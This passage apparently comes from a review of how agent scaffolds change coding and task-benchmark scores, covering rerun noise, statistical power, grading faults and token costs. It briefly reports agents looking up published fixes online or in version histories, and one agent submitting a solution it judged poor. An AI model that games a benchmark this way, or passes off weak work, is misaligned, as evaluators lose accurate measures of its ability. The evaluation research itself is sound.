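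*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., December 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs on a wider range of tasks. It used models from three families and gave every design the same tools, prompts and total token budget. Across 180 configurations, the effect depended on whether the work could be split up. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different figures separately, a design with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than the single agent in relative terms. On a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step depends on earlier ones, every multi-agent design scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. On web browsing, the best multi-agent design scored about 9% higher.

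They also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of the tasks. At that point there is less room for improvement, but messages between agents still use up part of the budget. If this holds for other work, better models will make multi-agent designs less useful on tasks of the same difficulty, though people may then give the agents harder tasks.

The strongest case for multi-agent designs is Anthropic's account of its own product, *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sends sub-agents running Claude Sonnet 4 to search the web in parallel. On Anthropic's internal research test, this system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task that suited the design was finding all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent failed because it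 searched for them one after another, while the sub-agents could divide the companies among themselves.

The comparison was also probably far from equal in token use. Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic argues that sub-agents are a good way to use more tokens than one context window can hold. That is plausible, and Kim and colleagues' results on financial analysis suggest that dividing parallel work can help even at an equal budget. But Anthropic's figure doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the design and how much from the extra tokens. Outsiders also can't check the figure, because the test is internal.

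Anthropic itself says that most coding tasks offer less parallel work than research does. Evidence from coding agents is consistent with this, although none of it isolates the effect of sub-agents. When Yang, Yu and Desell restricted Claude Code to running code, they also removed its sub-agents, and its success rate hardly changed. Hu and colleagues found that half of Claude Code's redundant file reading was the main agent rereading code that a sub-agent had already read. The sub-agents return summaries, so the main agent has to reopen the file when it needs the exact lines. Claude Code's sub-agents ran on a cheaper model, though, so when the code-search tool displaced them and the main model took over their work, the total cost rose.

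### What an ablation inside one scaffold leaves open

An ablation measures what a part adds to the rest of a particular scaffold. Fan and colleagues tested the plan and the tools only with a 128,000-token window and their best method of managing the history. A written plan might matter more in a short window, where the model could otherwise forget what it was doing, or less in a scaffold whose summaries already record the plan. Two parts that each add nothing alone might help when combined. For example, a critic is of little use unless the scaffold gives the model time to act on its objections.

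The result of a component test also depends on how well the experimenters built the component. Testing a weak planner tells us little about a good one, and instruction files written by developers did better than those written by models. We also can't assume that results from one scaffold apply to another when models have learned to use particular tools. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that model developers now train their models on the tools in their own products, which can make a model look dependent on a tool that a differently trained model would not need.

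Detecting small differences takes more runs than most of these experiments had. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once per task. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, reruns of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2 to 6 points. The 2-point loss that Fan and colleagues measured when they gave the largest Nemotron a plan could therefore be due to chance, as could a small gain. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the smallest model's 12-point improvement.

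Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated one machine-learning task 52 times with each of several combinations of agent and model. Results varied more between identical runs of one combination than between the averages of different combinations. Switching to a larger model also helped one agent more than twice as much as two others. Because of effects like these, adding up the gains from separate ablations is not a reliable way to measure a scaffold's value. Measuring it requires comparing complete scaffolds.

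## Whole scaffolds compared under a fixed model

A scaffold swap runs one model on the same tasks in two complete scaffolds, so the result includes the combined effects of each scaffold's parts. Most published comparisons include only one run of each scaffold, so readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better scaffold or from chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) addressed this by rerunning unchanged scaffolds and checking whether a swap changed the results more than a rerun did.

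### Three coding agents, run and rerun

Liu and Han compared Claude Code, its open-source rival OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which is the simple loop in this experiment. Claude Code and OpenCode give the model special tools for working with files, send it long instructions, and shorten the history when it grows too long. The only tool in mini-SWE-agent is a command line, and an attempt ends if the conversation no longer fits the context window. With every model call, mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, OpenCode 7,000 and Claude Code 16,600. Researchers also use mini-SWE-agent as a common scaffold to compare models, as Cuadron and Gupta (2026) did with ten models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

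Liu and Han drew two sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The hard set contained the 45 tasks that annotators had expected to take a programmer more than an hour, where they thought a scaffold would matter most. The larger set contained 447 of the remaining tasks. All seven models ran on the hard set, and four of them also ran on the larger one. The agents had no web access because many had looked up the published fix in early runs. Liu and Han set a common limit of 300 steps and otherwise left the scaffolds mostly as users get them.

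The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each agent solved, with reruns after the commas. (Two runs with Qwen3.8-27B lost a task or two to technical faults.)

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
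| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 | 19, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

Each of the three scaffolds came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scaffolds' average scores across all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other.

The larger set gives the more precise result. Averaged over its four models, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This fairly well rules out an average difference of more than two points between these two scaffolds on these models. That is a stronger result than the usual "no significant difference", which may only mean that an experiment was too small to find one. The bound is looser for single models. Claude Code was 1.8 and 1.4 points behind with the two Qwen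 models, and 1.6 and 2.0 points ahead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. In each case, Liu and Han could exclude only a difference above 5 points.

Claude Code reaches models from other companies through a translation layer, which might have lowered its scores with them. It didn't need that layer with Claude Opus 5.5, but it still didn't lead on the hard tasks. Its 2-point lead on the larger set was not significant after Liu and Han corrected for multiple comparisons.

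Two scaffolds can score the same while solving different tasks. To check for this, Liu and Han counted flips, tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. On the hard set, a rerun flipped 13% of tasks at the median, a scaffold swap also flipped 13%, and a change of model flipped 26%. Since every swap includes the ordinary variation between runs, the equal rates suggest that changing the scaffold added little beyond that variation.

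The comparison also showed no tasks that one scaffold reliably won. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which one scaffold in a pair solved a task and the other failed it in both runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of these cases and the winner changed in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce. The agents edited much the same files after a change of scaffold as after a rerun with the same one, and somewhat different files after a change of model.

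Total scores vary less between runs than results on individual tasks do, because tasks that flip from pass to fail are mostly offset by tasks that flip the other way. In the 2024 paper that introduced SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. But 32.7% of the tasks passed in at least one run, so a typical run solved only a little over half of those tasks.

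### Why 45 tasks can't settle a 13-point difference

When two agents each attempt the same tasks once, the tasks that both pass or both fail don't help to decide which agent is better. Only the disagreements count, and at a flip rate of 13% there are about six of them among 45 tasks. If the agents are equally good, each disagreement is a coin toss. The chance that n tosses all favour the same agent, whichever one it is, is

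2 × (1/2)^n

The chance that five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way is 6.3%, and for six tosses it is 3.1%. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. An agent that wins all five disagreements, a lead of 11 points, therefore misses the threshold, while one that wins all six, a lead of 13 points, only just meets it.

An agent that really was 13 points better would often fail to produce such a clean result. Some disagreements would go the other way by luck, and some pairs of runs would have fewer than six to begin with. Liu and Han calculate that one run of each agent would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. Researchers normally want a test with 80% power, which means that it detects a real effect of the stated size four times in five. At this flip rate, no difference on 45 tasks reaches 80%, however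 large it is. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points does. (Two of the 447 tasks could not be scored.)

Repeated runs help too. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between identical runs, and worked out how many runs per agent a comparison would need. Their results match a standard approximation:

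runs per agent ≈ 16σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference to be detected, both in points. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point gain about 36, while one run is enough for a 10-point gain. Extra runs reduce only the random variation between runs on those particular tasks. They can't show how the agents would do on other tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues also traced how identical runs diverge. They compared two runs of Qwen3-32B, with the model's randomness set to zero, on a task from Django, a web framework. The model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning in both runs, but at the next token it began a plan to search for a certain class in one run and a plan to check the source code in the other. In the first run, the model assumed it had the right file, then inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second,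 it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Scores on a single task can vary just as widely between runs outside coding. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Running each agent only once can give misleading results, even on the 445 tasks in Liu and Han's larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference that could have been taken as evidence against simple scaffolds if it were the only run. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

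### Pairs of model and scaffold that don't fit the pattern

A few combinations did show real effects. On the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, which is more than chance can easily explain. The likely cause is that OpenCode limited each response to 32,000 tokens and did not prompt the model to continue if it was still reasoning at that point. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code also cut off responses, in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit.

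Liu and Han tried to confirm this by changing OpenCode. On 73 affected tasks, raising the response limit about fourfold increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, just short of significance. In a separate test, adding Claude Code's message to continue raised success from 58.5% to 63.4%, which was also not significant. When they excluded tasks on which either agent had hit a limit, the deficit shrank to 3 to 5 points, so the response limit probably explains about half of it.

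OpenCode was also ahead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. It solved 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This result is less secure because it is the largest of 21 differences in the hard set, so it is probably partly due to luck. The two scaffolds were also less than 2 points apart with the same model on the larger set. Still, OpenCode's standing relative to the other two scaffolds varied across the seven models by more than chance would normally produce, so at least some of the variation is probably real.

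How scaffolds compare may also depend on whether the model's written reasoning is on. When Liu and Han switched it off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's success on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two scaffolds.

Mini-SWE-agent's lack of history management did less harm than one might expect. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 attempts in one run overflowed the 131,000-token context window. But the other scaffolds solved only 3 of those 11 tasks, so most were probably too hard for the model anyway. This agrees with the component tests, in which managing the history mattered far more in small windows than in large ones.

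These exceptions matter for evaluators because someone who tested Qwen3.8-27B only in OpenCode would have underestimated it by 8 or 9 points. A user could recover those points by switching to mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the three scaffolds.

### What the extra tokens buy

Costs varied much more than success rates, but again the pattern depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, an attempt cost $0.42 in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other scaffolds. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as OpenCode in the first run and 4 times as much in the second. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, which is not a detectable difference. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

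The number of tokens used depends on how much text the scaffold sends at the start, how much it adds to the history at each step, and how many steps the model takes. The scaffold with the shortest instructions doesn't always use the fewest tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because every step sends the whole history again, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

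Liu and Han also rescored the finished DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash runs on the larger set, counting every attempt that produced more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. The scaffolds had solved almost equal shares of the tasks before the rescoring. Afterward, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. A simple scaffold can thus do worse under a tight token limit even when it does equally well without one. But the agents didn't know about the limit and couldn't adapt to it, so a real limit might produce a smaller gap.

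Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a much bigger difference in token use. They ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in OpenCode and two other open-source agents, Goose and OpenHands. OpenHands can delegate to sub-agents and has explicit steps for checking its work. Success rates differed by at most 2 points with one model and 8 with the other. By the arithmetic above, 50 tasks with one run each are too few to distinguish such differences from chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

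I would not rely on that ratio. Goose's figure with Qwen 3.6 Plus averages about 750 tokens per step, which is too few if each step resends the instructions and history, as these agents normally do. Vats and Golev took token counts from each scaffold's own records, and they list differences in counting among the possible explanations. OpenHands and OpenCode, whose records they read in the same way, differed by less than a factor of two.

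### METR's test with longer tasks

METR measures time horizons with its own general-purpose scaffolds, and critics suspected that the models would perform better in commercial products. In a test METR published in February 2026, one of its researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons with those METR had measured in its own scaffolds.

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code was more elaborate than METR's scaffold, a simple loop, because Claude Code can start sub-agents to search code or plan. For GPT-5, METR's own scaffold, Triframe, was the more elaborate one, because it has an adviser on strategy as well as rated proposals for each action. Codex was closer to a simple loop, though it had a better tool for editing files and much longer instructions.

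METR used bootstrap samples to judge whether the differences were real. To make a sample, which imitates a repeat experiment, the researcher draws results at random from the original ones, putting each back before the next draw. The researcher calculates both scaffolds' time horizons from each of many samples and notes which is longer. If one scaffold is clearly better, it has the longer time horizon in nearly all the samples. The usual standard requires at least 97.5%.

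Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, the more elaborate scaffold, but could easily be due to chance. METR mentions preliminary measurements in which GPT-5 also did better in Triframe than in the simple loop, while Opus 4.5 did the opposite. Here too, the best scaffold seems to depend on the model.

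The scaffolds could still differ despite the even split in the samples, because time horizon estimates are imprecise, as METR's wide interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed. The test could miss an improvement large enough to matter in practice, so it supports the sceptics less firmly than Liu and Han's narrow interval does.

METR checked whether the products had run out of tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. METR plotted each agent's score against token use and saw that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. It repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. METR did not make the same check for Codex.

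The other limits mostly concern whether the test was fair to the products. METR had to connect Claude Code and Codex to its own testing software, and it describes the connections as rough. Both products are designed for a person to check in from time to time, but here the agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its own four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks extra instructions against giving up early could help moderately. It also tested plain GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version tuned for coding, which may work better in Codex. METR doubts this would even double the time horizon, but a gain of that size would be significant for a safety assessment.

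METR had also tried Claude Code with two earlier models and had not seen major improvements. It concludes that the products make no huge difference for recent models, which doesn't rule out a smaller one.

### Outside code repair

Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two more benchmarks. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two of their three scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

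*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader range of work. It gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits every guest, and files full of outdated and conflicting information. Twelve models attempted the tasks in five scaffolds (one model in only four), three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. The scaffolds' average success rates ranged from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while the models' averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%.

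Koc and colleagues calculate that the choice of model accounts for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of scaffold for 0.4%. Those shares depend heavily on which models they included, because a weak model increases the variation between models and so reduces the scaffold's share. Among the five strongest models, the scaffold's share rises to 16.5%, and a typical model's best and worst scaffolds are 9.9 points apart.

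Much of that gap comes from running other companies' models in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra scored between 62.4% and 65.3% in the other four scaffolds but 55.4% in Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped by a similar amount. OpenAI's models made more than twice as many tool calls in Claude Code as they did on average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better in Claude Code than in any other scaffold. Each score comes from 900 attempts, so rerun noise is unlikely to explain these differences. The effects partly cancel out, so averages over models hide them.

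The scaffolds' ranking depends on how the tasks are graded. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and many tasks require it to name the files it relied on. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place but only 152 passed, mostly because the others didn't name their sources. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about sources and outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, and the model that graded most of the tasks was also one of the models being tested. Four of the five scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of each other, so the order of those four means little.

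Liu and Han cite similar figures from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues. The gap between the best and worst scores was 4.9 points across five scaffolds using the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models using the same scaffold. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of models, because the gap would usually be wider among twelve scores than among five. Most of the results came from single runs, so part of the 4.9-point gap is probably noise.

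Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 82 tasks of the kind a research intern might do in *Act As a Real Researcher*. With Claude Opus 4.7, mini-SWE-agent solved 68.3%, Hermes 64.6% and Claude Code 62.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that minimal designs can outperform feature-heavy ones because minimal designs distract the model less. The top and bottom scores differ by only five tasks, which is too few to establish that. However, mini-SWE-agent also beat Claude Code by 1 to 5 points with each of the three other models that ran in both, so there is no sign that the larger scaffold helped.

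Engineering simulation is a harder test for simple designs because specialists have built elaborate agents for it. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) compared such agents with general coding agents. On 110 simulations in OpenFOAM, a program for fluid flow, a specialised system with six roles had scored 88.2%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and no specialised components scored 96.4%.

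This comparison changes the model as well as the scaffold. Shi and Zhang copied the specialised system's score from an earlier paper that used an older model, and the newer model may account for the whole lead. OpenCode with the weaker Qwen3.5-Plus scored only 77.2%. Their tests within Claude Code are more useful, though each rests on a single run. Telling the model to criticise its own work before running the simulation made no difference, with 106 of 110 cases solved either way. Requiring it to read a relevant OpenFOAM tutorial raised the number solved from 89 to 106. However, the benchmark's cases are adapted from the official tutorials, so this gain is probably larger than an engineer with a new problem would see. As with prepared skills, the useful addition was knowledge, which a plain coding agent could use without a team of specialised roles.

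### What popular products can and can't bound

An evaluator who tests a model in mini-SWE-agent probably won't underestimate by much how well it will repair code when users later run it in Claude Code. Averaged over Liu and Han's four models, the switch would add about a point at most. The spreadsheet and everyday tasks suggest that this also holds outside code repair, though the evidence there is thinner.

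The results don't set an upper limit on how well a scaffold could do. Claude Code, OpenCode and Codex are products for a broad public, so their developers have to consider speed, price and user experience as well as success. They also share the most important feature, which is letting the model run commands and see the results. Somebody who spent months building a scaffold for one dangerous task might find an improvement that none of these products contains.

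Averages also understate what a user can gain by choosing among scaffolds. For each of the five strongest models in ShellBench, the best of the five scaffolds scored 3 to 9 points above that model's average. Some of this gap is luck, since the highest of five noisy scores tends to be too high. But a user who tries several scaffolds and keeps the best one still gets part of the gain, which an evaluator who tries only one may miss.

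Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of Liu and Han's larger set with every scaffold, so no scaffold could have added more than 7 points. The hard set left more room for improvement, but in the first round of runs, eight of its 45 tasks were not solved by any combination of model and scaffold.

Scaffolds may help more on longer jobs. Cuadron and Gupta used mini-SWE-agent to run ten models on chains of 20 programming requests, where each request built on the code from the one before. On average the models completed 51% of the chains. Completion rose to 59% when the agent was alerted after each request that failed a hidden test and could try one repair. An ordinary scaffold has no access to hidden tests, but a user who can check the work could tell the agent the same thing. Cuadron and Gupta tested no other scaffold, so it is unknown whether Claude Code's planning and sub-agents would help over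 such a chain.

The scaffolds in these studies are mostly mature and widely used, and a less suitable one can do far worse. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Mistral's coding model Devstral-2 in two research scaffolds. It solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in their own minimal scaffold and 34.9% in one with more features, a gap many times larger than the variation between reruns.

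## Experiments in which the scaffold changed the result

Devstral-2 scored 29 points higher in one research scaffold than in another, and in several other experiments the same model also scored far higher in one scaffold than in another. One of those other experiments led a group of researchers known for doubting claims about agents to change how they run their own evaluations.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

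*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares two scaffolds on the hard version of CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. In late 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team ran Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, a scaffold they had built to work with many different models, and it scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then told them that the same model did much better in Claude Code. When they checked, it scored 78% there with the original grading. The difference is about 16 of the benchmark's 45 test tasks, far more than a rerun is likely to change.

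Carlini had also found faults in the grading. For each task, the team had run the paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a statistical range around those results. When the three runs agreed exactly, the range was a single value, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Some questions also had more than one reasonable reading. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted them on eight affected tasks, and removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online. This brought the score to 95%. The 95% can't be compared with CORE-Agent's 42%, because the 42% comes from the old grading and may also be too low.

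The other models the team mentions did not all benefit from the change:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |

With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored nine points below the older Opus 4.1, so anyone relying on that scaffold would have thought the newer model was worse.

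The leaderboard team includes Arvind Narayanan and Nitya Nadgir, who co-wrote *AI Agents That Matter*, which found leading agents needlessly complex. The team was surprised by the result and unsure of its cause. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. Neither possibility explains why the older Sonnet 4 gained 14 points, although that gain is only about six tasks and could partly be luck.

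The team had assumed they could compare many models using one scaffold, and they now think that assumption may have been wrong. They began looking for scaffolds that suit particular models, and called on AI companies to disclose the scaffold behind every score they publish. However, CORE-Agent, a specialised design, lost to Claude Code, a general-purpose product, so the result doesn't show that elaborate scaffolds beat simple ones. The team didn't report what either scaffold cost to run, so Claude Code may also have cost more.

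### Faults in the connection to a benchmark

Someone also has to connect a scaffold to the benchmark, and a bad connection can matter more than anything inside the scaffold. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the connection's effect using OpenClaw and the model GLM 5.1 on 350 code repairs in eight groups of programming languages.

The minimal connection put OpenClaw in the right environment, passed on the task and left the model to write out its patch as text. A patch includes line numbers and some of the surrounding code, which a program uses to locate each change. If the model gets a number wrong or leaves out the final line break, the program may be unable to apply the patch. Patches failed to apply on 69.1% of the tasks, and OpenClaw solved 19.3%. With the full connection, the model edited the files directly, and the benchmark's software produced the patch by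 comparing the files before and after. Fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply, and OpenClaw solved 71.2% of the tasks.

The model was probably almost as good at repairing code in the first case as in the second, since about 62% of the handwritten patches that applied were correct (19.3 out of 30.9). Most of the 52-point difference therefore came from the format of the answer.

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller fault of the same kind. Agents often committed their changes to the project's version history before submitting, which left the grader with an empty patch. Adding one check before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%.

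### Two broad comparisons of ready-made scaffolds

In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues used the full connection for every scaffold and ran each combination three times. The table gives average success, with the cost of one run through all 350 tasks in brackets. It leaves out a scaffold that an automatic method had developed on the same tasks.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
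|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% ($389) | 62.8% ($104) | 81.7% ($36) |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% ($338) | 60.9% ($87) | 79.8% ($50) |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% ($391) | 58.3% ($69) | 76.1% ($99) |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% ($513) | 56.8% ($91) | 76.5% ($41) |
| nanobot | 68.7% ($525) | 52.5% ($175) | 79.6% ($78) |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% ($86) | 38.5% ($39) | 71.5% ($12) |

The best and worst scaffolds were 24.3 points apart with Qwen and 10.2 points apart with both GLM and DeepSeek. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance, given three runs on 350 tasks. But GenericAgent came last with every model, and without it the gaps shrink to 10.3 points with Qwen, 4.4 with GLM and 5.6 with DeepSeek.

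Zheng and colleagues gave every scaffold an hour per task and, where it supported a step limit, 300 steps, but they did not equalise spending. GenericAgent's designers set out to save tokens, and with GLM it cost about 39 cents per solved task, compared with $1.52 for Hermes Agent. Its lower spending may explain some of its lost accuracy. But nanobot cost more than Hermes Agent with all three models and solved fewer tasks, so differences in spending don't explain the whole ranking.

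Zheng and colleagues also found that the tasks in languages other than Python had version histories that still contained the official fixes. When they removed these, Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw fell by 8 points. They ran the main comparison after the clean-up. Otherwise, a scaffold that encouraged looking through old versions might have appeared better at repairing code.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 office and software tasks, giving partial credit. For example, an agent that cleaned a set of sales data properly but wrote an incomplete report scored 79 out of 100. With nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

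Part of the trouble was that Qwen tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through the command line. Yao and colleagues found these failed calls on 33 of the 261 Qwen tasks they inspected in Goose, so the missing tool can't be the only cause. In some runs, the model made the right decisions but kept reconsidering how to carry them out and never wrote a plan.

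Yao and colleagues also found a defect in Nanobot, which had the lowest overall average. In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nanobot shortened the history so aggressively that it removed a tool's output before the model had seen it, and the model had to retrieve the same information again. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost about 95 cents per task, three times as much as OpenClaw, and fully completed 24.8% of tasks compared with OpenClaw's 31.0%. Yao and colleagues report costs but did not hold them equal across scaffolds.

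Yao and colleagues also checked how much a user could gain by matching scaffolds to models. They chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then compared those choices with a single scaffold for all the models on other tasks. The average score changed by no more than 0.14 points, although the share of fully completed tasks rose by about 2.6 points. Someone who already had one good scaffold could therefore gain little from most of the 5-to-9-point gaps. They ran each combination only once, so some of the original gaps may have been noise.

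### A pre-registered test on GAIA

Starace published his hypotheses and methods before collecting results, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering finding afterwards. He gave five models 139 of GAIA's public questions, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was a simple loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then received a fresh prompt to carry it out.

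The biggest effect was with Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2, where the simple loop scored 56% and the three-role scaffold scored 84%. This 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a fault in the software connecting to Anthropic's models, which disrupted the two elaborate scaffolds most. Excluding those attempts may leave out some of the harder questions. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, but penalizes the scaffolds for a fault they didn't cause.

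Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. He tested this with a regression that let each scaffold's effect vary by model, and the effects did vary (p < 0.0001). On Level 2, however, Anthropic's stronger models gained more from the three-role scaffold. With the faulty attempts excluded, its advantage over the simple loop was 19 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 for Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for Opus 4.7, Anthropic's strongest model in the test. The advantage was 6 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 for GPT-5.5, and either difference could be due to chance. The prediction did hold for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points with Haiku, 13 with Sonnet and 3 with Opus.

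These figures combine the effects of the scaffold's design and its tools. The simple loop had a web browser instead of the others' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Across the two levels, both elaborate scaffolds improved Opus's odds of a correct answer by about the same amount, as one would expect if the tools they shared accounted for much of the improvement.

Comparing the two elaborate scaffolds avoids this problem. On Level 2, Gemini scored 86% with separate planning and 75% with the three roles. But Haiku scored only 23% with separate planning on Level 1, well below its score with either of the other scaffolds. So how a scaffold organises the work can affect the score even when the tools are the same, and a design that suits one model may lower another's score.

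Starace measured tool calls and output tokens without equalising them, but the simple loop used the most of both. It averaged 22 tool calls and 4,800 output tokens per attempt on Level 2, compared with about 9 calls and 3,100 tokens for the three-role scaffold. Extra generation therefore can't explain the three-role scaffold's advantage. However, to control costs, Starace departed from his plan and ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A separate planning step may have replaced some of the reasoning that the models would normally have done.

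### Reasoning effort and scaffolds confused

Comparisons of scaffolds can also mislead when the model's settings change along with the scaffold. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 tasks on the live web, such as comparing products and planning trips. An agent passed if its work was complete enough to use and the pages it cited supported its claims. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the pass rate was 32.5% in Codex, 22.1% in Goose, 20.8% in Pi and 13.0% in Qwen Code. Huang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold matters substantially even with the same model.

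But Luna ran at high reasoning effort in Codex and at medium effort in the other three scaffolds. That difference alone could explain the gap. When Huang and colleagues varied the effort of another model, GPT-6 Sol, inside Codex, it passed 28.6% of tasks at medium effort and 39.0% at high effort. In Qwen Code, it passed 32.5% at medium effort. They put Codex ahead by comparing this with its high-effort score, but at medium effort GPT-6 Sol passed three more tasks in Qwen Code than in Codex.

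The three scaffolds that ran Luna at medium effort can be compared more fairly. They passed 10, 16 and 17 tasks in one run each, a spread that could plausibly be luck. Huang and colleagues estimated costs but did not equalise them.

### Large systems on hard problems

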